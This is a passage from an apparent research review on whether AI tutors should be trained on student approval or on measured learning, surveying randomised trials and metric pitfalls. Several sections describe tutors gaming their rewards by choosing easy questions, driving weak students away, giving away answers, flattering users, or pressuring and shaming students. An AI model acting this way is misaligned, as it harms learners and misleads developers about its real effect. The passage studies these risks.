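A developer could also randomise features of the feedback. For example, the tutor might ask half of the students for a second attempt before it explains. It might also mention progress since the last attempt to half of the students who are asked and half of those who are not. Every student's exam score counts in both comparisons, so a trial with 784 students could test both features. This works well only if the benefit of one feature does not depend much on the other.

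According to Adak and colleagues, rewards for individual responses are easier for a model to learn from but also easier to game, while rewards based on delayed outcomes track student learning more closely but are noisier.

Language models make the problem harder because they can write a new comment for every student, so no group of students sees the same one. A developer could train a reward model to predict an unaided test score from the student's work and the comment, then train the tutor to write comments with high predicted scores. This would be the usual method for training on ratings, with test scores in their place, and it would have the same weakness. With heavy training, the tutor would learn to write comments that the reward model wrongly scores as effective. None of the systems described here trained a language model's wording on real learning outcomes. AXIS and CK-12's system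 chose among explanations and hints that people had written, Bassen and colleagues' system chose activities, and Chung and colleagues' algorithm chose the difficulty of problems.

### Teaching to the test and choosing easy questions

Training on test scores favours whatever prepares students for that test. If the test covers five of a course's ten topics, a tutor can raise scores by teaching only those five. If the questions repeat from year to year, it can drill the answers. Carrell and West's study of calculus professors found that human teaching can also improve results on the immediate exam without improving results in later courses. Developers can make teaching to the test harder by writing new questions for each test and including unfamiliar tasks. They should also keep one test out of training to check whether the gains carry over.

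A system that chooses the questions as well as the comments has an easier way to succeed. If the reward is a correct answer to the next question, it can choose a simple one. The ability estimate in CK-12's system guards against this by taking difficulty into account. It uses a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, a student with θ = 0 has a 91% chance of answering an easy question (*b* = −2) correctly and a 45% chance on a hard one (*b* = 1). A correct answer to the easy question is likely anyway, so it raises the estimate of θ very little.

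The correction depends on the difficulty figures staying accurate. If a tutor coaches students on a hard question, the question becomes easier for them, but the model still counts a correct answer as evidence of high ability. Training could then favour coaching on the questions whose difficulty the model overestimates most.

### Correct answers without recorded mastery

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) proposes using a student's mastery to limit what a tutor may do instead of adding it to the reward. The tutor is still rewarded for engagement, but it can choose a topic only if its estimate of the student's mastery of every prerequisite is high enough. It must also keep measures of poor teaching, such as activity without progress, below set limits. In a simple example with two choices, an empty activity earns a reward of 1 and a useful one earns 0.6. A tutor trained the ordinary way chose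 the empty activity 99.9% of the time, while one trained with MC-CPO almost never did.

To show that real platforms have this problem, Olukola and Rahimi counted correct answers that came without a recorded gain in mastery, which they interpret as engagement without learning. They report that these answers made up 26.5% of interactions on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese platform, and 3.1% in XES3G5M, a set of records from a Chinese mathematics platform. In the paper's summary, they describe analysing over 21 million interactions, but the counts cover about 540,000.

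The 26.5% figure from Junyi counts a correct answer as a failure whenever the platform did not move the student up a level, so a failure does not necessarily mean the student learned nothing. If a platform moved students up after every fourth correct answer, three quarters of correct answers would count as failures, however much the students were learning. A student already at the top level could never be counted as succeeding. Practice on familiar material can also strengthen memory without raising a student's level. Some of the 26.5% may be lucky guesses or answers taken from hints, but the measure cannot separate them from useful practice.

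The XES3G5M figure has a different problem. Those records had no separate measure of mastery, so the researchers calculated it from the answers with a moving average. In the usual form of that calculation, a correct answer changes the mastery estimate *K* to

new *K* = *K* + 0.08 × (1 − *K*)

This is always an increase unless *K* is already 1, so a correct answer without a gain is almost impossible by definition. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the lower rate to differences between the two groups of students, but the calculation alone would keep it low.

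They also report that MC-CPO increased mastery gains by 18.3% with the Junyi data and 54.0% with XES3G5M. The learners were simulated, in environments that used topics and prerequisites from the real platforms. On all five reported measures, the comparison methods had the same results with XES3G5M as in an earlier, wholly artificial course, although the two courses supposedly had different numbers of topics. The real records therefore seem unlikely to have influenced those results.

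A better test of the measure would follow real students. Researchers could compare students of similar ability who had all answered correctly, some of whom had moved up a level as a result and some of whom had not, by testing them without help a week later. If both groups did equally well, a missing upgrade would not be evidence that a student had learned less.

Limiting a tutor's choices by the student's mastery may still be a good idea, since it could stop the tutor from setting work the student has no chance of understanding. But it needs a measure of mastery that the tutor cannot raise by asking easy questions or giving away answers.

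### Students who leave and students who learn fastest

A tutor can raise the average score by driving away weak students. Suppose that in a group of 100 students, half would score 40 on the final test and half would score 80, for an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. If a harsh tutor teaches nothing but causes 20 of the weaker students to quit, the average of those who remain rises to 65. This looks like an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, larger than the effect in the Taipei trial.

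In Taipei, the researchers excluded 26.7% of the students with the fixed sequence and 26.2% of those with the adaptive one, so unequal losses probably do not explain the result. Schmucker and colleagues left out practice sessions in which students answered fewer than five questions, so their analysis could have missed the harm from a hint that made students give up early. Developers can avoid this problem by trying to test everyone who started, including those who stopped using the tutor, and by measuring drop-out as a separate outcome.

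Rewarding average progress can also favour students who improve quickly. Suppose brief comments raise the scores of 60 fast learners by 10 points each and lower those of 40 slower learners by 5. The average rises by 4 points, so training would lead the AI to give everyone brief comments. Fast learners may also supply more of the data. If each answer counts equally, a student who answers 200 questions has ten times as much influence on the choice of comments as one who answers 20.

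A system could learn to give the two groups different comments, but this requires more data. Schmucker and colleagues found that the effects of help often varied too little between students for personalisation to work better than giving everyone the same best option. Limits based on mastery can also disadvantage slower learners, who would spend longer on a narrow range of topics, as Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge. A simpler safeguard is to give each student equal weight and reject any change that lowers the scores of those who started furthest behind.

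## Randomised trials of AI tutors and AI feedback

Developers have not yet trained the wording of an AI tutor on real students' test results, but they have built many tutors designed to teach, usually by giving an existing model careful instructions. Randomised trials test whether students learn more from these tutors than from an ordinary chatbot, a teacher or a textbook. Some also recorded what students thought of the tutor, how much they used it, or how well they did with its help. Developers can collect these measures easily, so it is useful to know whether they predicted how much students learned.

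### A plain chatbot and a tutor with guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand mathematics students in three grades at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes used GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions and input from teachers that led it to give hints instead of answers. The control classes had only their notes and textbook.

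The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum and reviewed topics the course had already taught. In each session, students first worked on practice problems with whatever help they had been assigned. Then they took an exam alone, without any resources.

| Compared with the control classes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Students' own impression | Learned as much | Did better |
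| Exam score, without help | 17% lower | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control classes' scores. If the control classes had averaged 30 out of 100 on both parts, students with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam, and students with GPT Tutor about 68 in practice and 30 on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues found that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, without noticing that they were learning less. Students more often used GPT Tutor to get help or check their own attempts, but they overestimated its benefits. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they thought they had performed significantly better than they would have without it.

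A developer choosing between the two chatbots could have used any of the three measures, since GPT Tutor did better on all of them. Practice scores and students' impressions would have misled a school deciding whether to provide a chatbot at all. As with simulated students, a measure that exaggerates every chatbot's benefits can still be useful for training if it ranks them correctly. But heavy training may make the ranking wrong. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded a tutor only for how well a simulated student did with its help, the tutor learned to give away the answers.

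The exam came straight after practice, so the trial did not measure retention. It also cannot show which of GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented the harm.

### How much a tutor should hold back

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that restricting help is not always safer, contrary to what GPT Tutor's results might suggest. The experiment involved 334 university students preparing for an exam that paid for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and others could use the tutor throughout.

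Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. If 0.23 is the average effect across two groups of equal size, the benefit was about 0.34 for students with unrestricted access and 0.13 for those who had to read first.

GPT Tutor withheld answers, while Fischer and colleagues delayed all help, including explanations that might have made the reading easier. Students in the Fischer trial also had a reason to learn the material, because they could earn money on the exam, whereas the Turkish students could finish a practice problem by copying. A rubric that rewards a tutor for making students wait would have favoured the worse version in the Fischer trial.

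### Carefully prepared tutors

The best-known positive result comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 students one lesson in an active-learning class and another through an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. The tutor roughly doubled learning gains on a test straight after the lesson, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). Students also felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, so someone choosing between the methods by student opinion would have picked the one that taught more.

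That agreement may be partly because the tutor was compared with an active class. Deslauriers and colleagues found that physics students at Harvard underestimated how much they learned in active classes, so even an unremarkable alternative might have felt better. Potkalitsky notes in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that this tutor had the correct solutions in advance, gave help one step at a time and made students attempt the work before it explained anything. The researchers also wrote the tests to cover the same material. Students might do less well with other AI tutors, or with this one if they were tested months later.

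Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, Eedi's website offered one of three kinds of help. In some sessions, the pupil chatted with a person. In others, LearnLM drafted the chat messages and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it, but pupils still believed they were chatting with a person. In the rest, pupils received only prewritten hints.

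*Research Notes*, a Stanford summary, reports that the supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with little or no editing. LearnLM and the human tutors were equally good at helping pupils correct their mistakes, so that measure alone would have missed the difference between them on later, harder topics. On those topics, pupils succeeded 66% of the time after LearnLM's help, 61% after a human tutor's and 56% after the prewritten hints.

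The difference could still be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 66% from one of 61% takes about 1,450 independent answers in each group, and answers from the same pupil are not independent. An expert was also available to fix LearnLM's messages during the trial, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform alone.

AI can also improve teaching by helping human tutors. In a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests messages to tutors as they work, Wang and colleagues found that pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, with the largest gains among pupils of the least experienced tutors. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tutors with AI suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Most tutoring rubrics reward these habits, so the trial gives the rubrics some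 support. But it did not vary the habits separately, and the suggestions may have helped in other ways.

### Streaks of correct answers and a test a week later

Most of these trials tested students within minutes, but Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues waited a week in a trial with more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Tennessee. All the pupils used NUMI, a practice website with short videos, exercises and worked solutions. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor, which offered hints about where to start and led pupils through their mistakes step by step. The researchers also randomly chose half of all pupils to follow a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

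Each pupil practised one of two topics, again chosen at random, and was later tested on both. A pupil who was already good at mathematics would do well on both, so a better score on the practised topic was a sign that practice had helped.

The mastery rule led pupils without AI to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share of them who reached three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, pupils with the rule did no better than pupils without it.

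Some pupils may have forgotten what they had learned, but pupils can also get streaks just by answering more questions. A pupil who gets each question right half the time has a 12.5% chance of answering the first three correctly. Over ten questions, the same pupil has about a 51% chance of getting three in a row right at some point, even without learning anything. Pupils with both the rule and the AI tutor attempted an average of 9.7 questions in the first exercise. Rewarding a tutor for streaks could therefore produce one that only keeps pupils answering.

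Among pupils following the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, although it took them nearly three minutes longer. These figures are only suggestive, because they cover only pupils who made mistakes, and the AI tutor affected which pupils made them.

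On the delayed test, pupils with AI and the mastery rule answered the question from the first exercise correctly 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for pupils with the rule alone. If the tutor had no effect, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 6.5% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that the 3.2-point gain is nearly as large as the benefit of practising at all, which was about 4.3 points for pupils with neither AI nor the rule. Pupils with AI did no better than those with the rule alone on the matching question from the topic they had not practised.

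Both in-session measures rose, but only the rise in success on the next question after a mistake came with an apparent gain a week later. That measure is harder to inflate than a streak because the pupil gets one chance to solve a new problem. It still depends on what the tutor does just beforehand, since NUMI's AI tutor could also give a hint before the pupil answered. The researchers estimate that such hints explain most of the advantage on the second question, but not all of it on the third.

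Because the AI tutor's pace was slower, pupils who used it reached fewer of the later questions in the roughly 50 minutes they had. A reward based only on the first exercise would not account for the questions they didn't reach.

### Tutors that students rarely talk to

NUMI's tutor stepped in after mistakes, whether or not a pupil asked for help. Most chatbots wait for a question, which many students never ask. Oreopoulos and Low studied this over two years at 18 middle schools in the same Tennessee district. Within each school, they randomly chose grades to use Khan Academy, a practice website, with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students without supplying answers, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual lessons and software.

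Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation raised them by 0.14 standard deviations. These gains are about what one would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, based on earlier research, so Khanmigo may have added little. The trial could not isolate Khanmigo's effect, because the grades also differed in which exercises they practised and how the software chose them.

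Students had little contact with the tutor. Although 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, the typical student sent it nothing on two thirds of the days they practised and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, but the researchers detected no change in how often students used the tutor.

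Low use limits what better feedback can achieve. Suppose improved comments would raise a student's score by 0.2 standard deviations if the student used the tutor after every mistake. If students use it in only 17% of the sessions in which they make a mistake, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the average gain is 0.034 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 students in each group to detect that reliably, so a developer could make a tutor much better and be unable to tell.

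The remedial programme also shows how measuring only current users can hide a tutor's success. Students left the sessions once their scores were high enough, so a good tutor would lose the students it had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept students in the analysis after they left. Among students still in the sessions, those in the treated group had been significantly weaker to begin with.

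Getting students to spend more time with a tutor does not necessarily improve learning. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it alone never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having an adult sit with the children and encourage them added one to four minutes a week but did not improve their reading. Total use was still so low that the trials provide little evidence about the effects of heavier use.

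### Falling grades at the University of Maryland

The most discouraging result comes from a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to offer an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructor had selected.

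In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all the courses, including those that could only be compared with a similar course, grades fell by an estimated 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. Estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not gone to university.

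Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these effects are too large to believe. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those who did had just one session. If the whole fall in grades came from the users, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Their participation would have had to fall by 6 standard deviations. Use may have been higher in the courses behind the 0.37 estimate, but it would have to be several times higher to make these numbers plausible.

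Offering the assistant could have affected students who never opened it. Instructors who offered it may have run their courses differently, or their students may have taken it as permission to use other chatbots. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers randomised 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students individually, and instructors differ in how they mark and how many online activities they set. A few strict markers in one group could shift its average grade.

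Even if the fall is real, it is not evidence against tutors designed to teach. Bartanen points out that the assistant answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

Liu and colleagues note that the assistant did not improve homework scores either, so better assisted work was not hiding a loss of skill. Participation and grades fell together, but differences in how the two groups of instructors ran their courses could have lowered both, so a drop in participation may not be a useful warning of lower grades.

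Liu also led a more encouraging study, which Barshay (2026) describes in *Same researcher, opposite results*. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona had access to Goblins, an AI tutor that talks to pupils aloud and draws on a shared whiteboard. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all.

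The study was not a randomised trial, and pupils who practise more may already be more motivated. Its usage figures are more informative. Half of the pupils did at least two problems a week, perhaps because teachers assigned the problems and pupils could speak instead of type. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week or more.

### Engagement and confidence without higher scores

Students sometimes respond well to AI without learning more. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, Rojas compared two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The 29 students in one section could use AI with guidance, while the 28 in the other could not use it. The students with AI said they were more confident, engaged and efficient, participated more successfully in class activities and were more eager to keep using AI. Their exam scores and final grades were no better than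 those of the students without AI.

With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or larger, so Rojas could have missed a smaller benefit or harm from AI. The two classes may also have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who saw only the survey would have been confident of a benefit that the exams did not show.

Adak and colleagues describe a similar result for Ruffle&Riley, a system in which two AI characters discuss a lesson with the student. The system increased engagement, but students did not learn significantly more in the short term than by reading. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a tutor based on course materials in an introductory marketing course. The tutor made no significant difference to students' interest, confidence or results, and how often students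 used it did not predict those outcomes.

### Trials that change only the feedback

Most of these trials gave one group a tutor and the other group something quite different. To decide which kinds of comment to reward, a developer needs to know what happens when only the kind of comment changes.

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% without any. Gains were somewhat smaller with the human hints than with ChatGPT's in all four subject areas, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Each combination of condition and subject had only about 23 people. The trial compared hints by source, so it does not show which features of a hint were useful.

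Worden and colleagues (2026) found that the length and emotional framing of AI feedback changed learners' experience, according to Adak and colleagues. Adak and colleagues also cite this work among studies whose results depended on how people moderated the AI's help, how the AI structured its feedback, or when researchers tested learning. Length and warmth are among the easiest features for a model to change when training rewards approval, so experiments that measure their effects on both ratings and delayed test scores would be especially valuable.

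For programming, the closest test comes from Chung and colleagues, who compared three chatbot styles in their five-month course and found no significant differences on an unaided exam. For writing, Naveed and Fain measured how much people's emails improved with AI comments, but did not ask them to write another email without help. A trial could address this gap by giving students different kinds of comment on one essay, then asking them to write an essay on a new subject some weeks later. Markers who did not know which comments each student had received could score both the revised essay and the new one. If the comments that most improved the revision did little to improve the new essay, rewarding an AI for better revisions would be a mistake.

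### How few studies measure learning

Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of AI tutors, covering work up to the end of August 2026, and sorted them by the strongest kind of evidence each provides about learners.

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Part of the system works, or its individual responses are sound | 12 |
| The teaching looks good to people or a model judge | 49 |
| Learners do better on the task or behave differently while using the tutor | 17 |
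| Real people learn more | 9 |
| Learning transfers to new tasks or lasts | 1 |

Some of the 78 studies in the first three rows had no reason to test learning, because they were about narrower problems such as building a simulated student. But of the 34 that reported some outcome for a learner or a task, 24 did not measure what people had learned. Most of the research is about mathematics, programming and other subjects whose answers are easy to mark, which leaves out much of the work people want feedback on.

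A 2026 Stanford review of AI in schools found a similar shortage. According to a summary by Oreopoulos and colleagues, the number of studies is growing quickly, but far fewer rigorously test cause and effect. Students often perform better while they have AI, but evidence on what they can do without it is limited and mixed. Tools that support students' reasoning and discourage copying answers look more promising than general-purpose chatbots.

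The published trials may also give too favourable a picture. Eedi warns in *AI in education 7: five things I learned* that studies finding no effect are much less likely to be published. It also discloses that a second trial of its own homework platform found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Eedi attributes this to how schools used the platform, since only 33% of teachers in that trial used it in the classroom. That may be right, but Eedi has an interest in blaming the schools rather than its product.

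## What is lost when approval is dropped, and how the two might be combined

A trial can show whether a tutor's students learned more, but the result may take months and seldom shows what went wrong. Approval ratings arrive within minutes and reflect how the tutor treated the student. A developer who stopped collecting them might train a tutor that students refuse to use.

### What a thumbs-down can reveal

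Suppose a student asks whether the opening of an essay is clear, and the tutor replies with a lecture on footnotes. The advice might raise the student's next mark, but the student knows at once that the tutor has misread the request, and can flag this with a thumbs-down. A student can also use a thumbs-down to flag a sneering remark that has no measurable effect on exam results.

Other people find it hard to judge what a student wants. To check their simulated students, two members of Puech's team read descriptions of students and picked which of two tutoring answers each student would prefer. They agreed on 69.6% of 204 comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. The students were invented, so nobody could tell which picks were right, but the result suggests that a panel of teachers could not simply replace students' own ratings.

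A developer could read complaints without turning them into a reward, but would still have to work out what each one means. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a student rated a chatbot less reliable because it had correctly contradicted them. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses a model to judge, from a student's reactions, which of two tutors suits them. Complaints and requests for a different approach count against a tutor, even if the tutor then adapts. This is a sensible way to learn whether students like a tutor's style, but as a reward it would penalise useful questions that students find annoying.

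Asking people why they disliked a response would help. Reports of rudeness or a misread request could lower the reward directly. A developer should check reports of errors against a correct solution, and give little weight to complaints that the work was too hard until test results arrive.

### Feedback that people ignore

People who resent a comment may reject it or give up on the goal, two of the four responses that Kluger and DeNisi describe. Suppose a blunt comment raises later scores by 0.3 standard deviations among students who act on it, but only 40% do. The average benefit across all students is 0.12 standard deviations. If a gentler comment raises scores by 0.2 among students who act on it, and 80% do, the average benefit is higher, at 0.16.

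Sun and colleagues' trial in surgical training offers some evidence that encouragement helps motivation. But pupils rarely wrote to Khanmigo even though it was not harsh, so a pleasant manner may not be enough to get students to use a tutor. Neither trial tested whether students are more likely to act on comments they rate highly.

Measuring students' progress also captures the effect of feedback on motivation, provided that developers test everyone who started, including those who quit. In the example, the gentler comment would come out ahead on test scores alone. Rubrics and most simulated students miss this effect, because neither method involves students who get discouraged or quit.

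Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained mathematics tutors with a simulated student that had to solve a new problem after each dialogue. They hid the tutor's messages during this test, so the student could use only what it had written itself. This removes a major weakness of earlier simulations, in which the student could reread the tutor's help. The reward was mainly the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

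gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

Training the largest tutor raised the share of its moves that asked the student to justify something from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the reward did not explicitly include this. Affirmations stayed rare, at 1.7% before training and 2.0% after. Encouraging a simulated student did not increase the tutor's reward, and Macina and colleagues suggest adding other goals to the reward to address this.

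### When people want the work done

Many people who show a model their work do not want a lesson. Someone disputing a parking fine may want a letter they can send tonight and may never need to write another. A model rewarded only for what people can later do without help would get no reward for writing that letter well.

This is a good reason not to reward learning everywhere, but it does not show that approval ratings respect people's autonomy. A rating records a reaction to one response, which may conflict with what the person wants overall. A student who wants to pass an exam may give a thumbs-up to a response that provides a solution to copy. Medzerian (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*, reports University of Southern California research that found most students use AI tools as shortcuts unless professors guide them toward more thoughtful use. Some of those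 students may regret the shortcut later, while others may have reasonably decided that the assignment was not worth their time. To respect both groups, a model needs information about what they want the help for.

### What developers' published rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. The document also asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and support people's growth, but warns against paternalism and moralising, which people find disrespectful.

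In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) similarly asks models that comment on people's ideas or work to act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. In one example, a user asks about a haiku that lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply compliments some details, suggests adding another and mentions the pattern, while noting that modern haiku need not follow it. OpenAI rejects a purely complimentary reply because it doesn't mention the pattern. But users can override the rule against sycophancy, so someone who wants only encouragement can ask for it.

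The rules differ on who decides whether a person should get a lesson. Askell and colleagues emphasise what the person would want on reflection. In an example from OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade class and tells it to give hints instead of the solution. If a student demands the answer, the developer's instruction takes precedence. Letting the developer decide is easier to defend in a school, where teachers already decide how pupils practise, than in a general-purpose chatbot for adults.

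These rules describe intentions, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of them. It is also hard to build a reward signal from what a person would endorse on reflection, because developers rarely ask people what they think of a response weeks later.

### Study modes that people choose

Developers can also let people say when they want to learn. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which asks guiding questions and checks understanding instead of giving quick answers. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* explains that the mode runs on written instructions that the company prepared with teachers and other experts. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* notes that students could switch back to ordinary ChatGPT at any time, and that parents and schools could not lock the mode on. Anthropic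 had introduced a similar mode for Claude earlier that year.

A student who turns on study mode on Sunday may turn it off on Thursday night, when an essay is due. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two features that address this. The first is Study Hours, which teenagers or their parents can set and during which study mode is on by default. The second is a reminder to use study mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework. Teenagers who set their own hours can decide before a deadline is close. If their parents set the hours, study mode may teach just as well, but it no longer reflects the teenager's own choice.

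OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, and described the early results as encouraging. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* calls them mixed, because only the microeconomics students did better with study mode than with traditional methods. Because the trial assigned students to study mode, it cannot show how many would choose it or keep it on.

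OpenAI's usage figures do not settle this either. *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that 58% of conversations in which people tested themselves included the learner's own attempt, and 51% included a request for practice. But the company says its broader analysis of homework conversations cannot yet show how often people are practising productively and how often they just want a quick answer.

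According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the company planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works from "iteration and student feedback". If that feedback consists mainly of ratings, training could gradually make the hints easier. Students who choose study mode want to learn, but they may be no better than others at judging whether a hint taught them anything.

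### Improvement without a test

An exam can show whether a student has learned to add fractions, but not whether a short story has improved. A rubric might reward vivid detail and a clear plot, and a model trained on it could push every writer toward the same kind of story. Writers have a good claim to judge feedback on their own fiction because they know what they were trying to do, but they may still prefer flattery. To address this, writers could state an aim, such as making readers suspect the wrong character, before they see any feedback. New readers could then report whether the revision achieves it. To measure learning, these readers would judge the writer's next story, written without help.

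When a model gives feedback on students' arguments, it may wrongly count agreement with its own view as progress. Developers could instead measure skills that do not depend on the conclusion students reach, such as stating the best objection to their position or finding an unsupported step in their argument.

Personal decisions are even harder to judge by their results, which may take years to appear and may depend heavily on luck. Counting an apology as a good outcome, as a developer might after reading Cheng and colleagues' experiments, assumes that the person owed one.

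Anthropic's research on personal guidance scored Claude's conduct instead of the outcome. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. One common failure was agreeing that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. This approach avoids deciding how people should live, but it does not show whether they make better decisions. Rewarding learning makes little sense here unless people have said what they want to get better at.

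### What tracking learners costs in privacy

A developer can use a thumbs-down without knowing who gave it. To use a delayed test, the developer needs a record linking a person's work to the comments on it and to their results weeks later. That record may contain the person's mistakes, political opinions or family troubles.

Developers are building tools for this kind of measurement. When OpenAI launched study mode, it said it was exploring ways to track students' progress across conversations. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes measures developed with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research centre to follow learners over time. Such measures could supply the delayed results that most research on AI tutors lacks. They could also produce records that parents, schools or employers would like to see, and students who expect others to read those records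 may hide their confusion from the tutor.

To compare two feedback policies over a term, a developer needs only each student's assigned policy and test scores, and can delete the conversations. Training a reward model to predict which comments help also requires the comments and the students' work. The more precisely a developer wants to measure how much individual comments help, the more private material it has to keep.

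### Pressure, withholding and dependence

Training on test scores rewards whatever raises them, which could include nagging, shaming or withholding an explanation until the student finishes another exercise. If two more hours of practice improve a score, a message that frightens the student into practising could earn a high reward even if the student loses sleep, because the test doesn't measure sleep. This is a prediction, but AI systems trained on simpler rewards have learned to raise the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

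A tutor could also teach well but never leave students to work on their own. When Macina and colleagues trained a tutor, the share of its moves that asked the student to work independently fell to zero. Each simulated session covered one problem and ended with one test, so training could not reward the tutor for gradually withdrawing its help over several problems. Real students taught this way might do well on each test but get little practice at starting a problem alone.

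Rewarding improvement creates a further risk if the tutor can influence the starting score. A tutor that talks to students before the pre-test could undermine their confidence and then get credit for their recovery. Macina and colleagues avoided this by measuring the simulated student's ability before any dialogue began.

Developers can rule out some tactics directly. A tutor should let students stop, never threaten or shame them, and give a direct explanation after a reasonable number of attempts. Penalizing study time would also help, so that a gain made in one hour scores higher than the same gain in three. A sudden fall in approval could alert the developer to pressure on students that the rules missed. Approval would be less useful for detecting dependence, because students who depend on a tutor may still be happy with it.

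Students should also know what the tutor's training rewards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. A student who knows that a tutor withholds answers to improve later test scores can object or use something else.

### A weighted sum or a minimum

The simplest way to combine approval and learning is a weighted sum. Suppose a developer has three feedback policies. Under the reassuring policy, the AI praises students and corrects them lightly. Under the guiding policy, it asks questions and explains when students are stuck. Under the demanding policy, it makes them redo everything. Approval is the average rating out of 10, and learning is the average points gained on a test taken later without help.

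| Policy | Approval | Learning | Sum with equal weights | Sum with 0.7 on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | **6.9** |
| Guiding | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Demanding | 3 | 10 | **6.5** | 5.1 |

The demanding policy wins until approval has more than about 57% of the weight, and above that the reassuring policy wins. The guiding policy cannot win with any weights.

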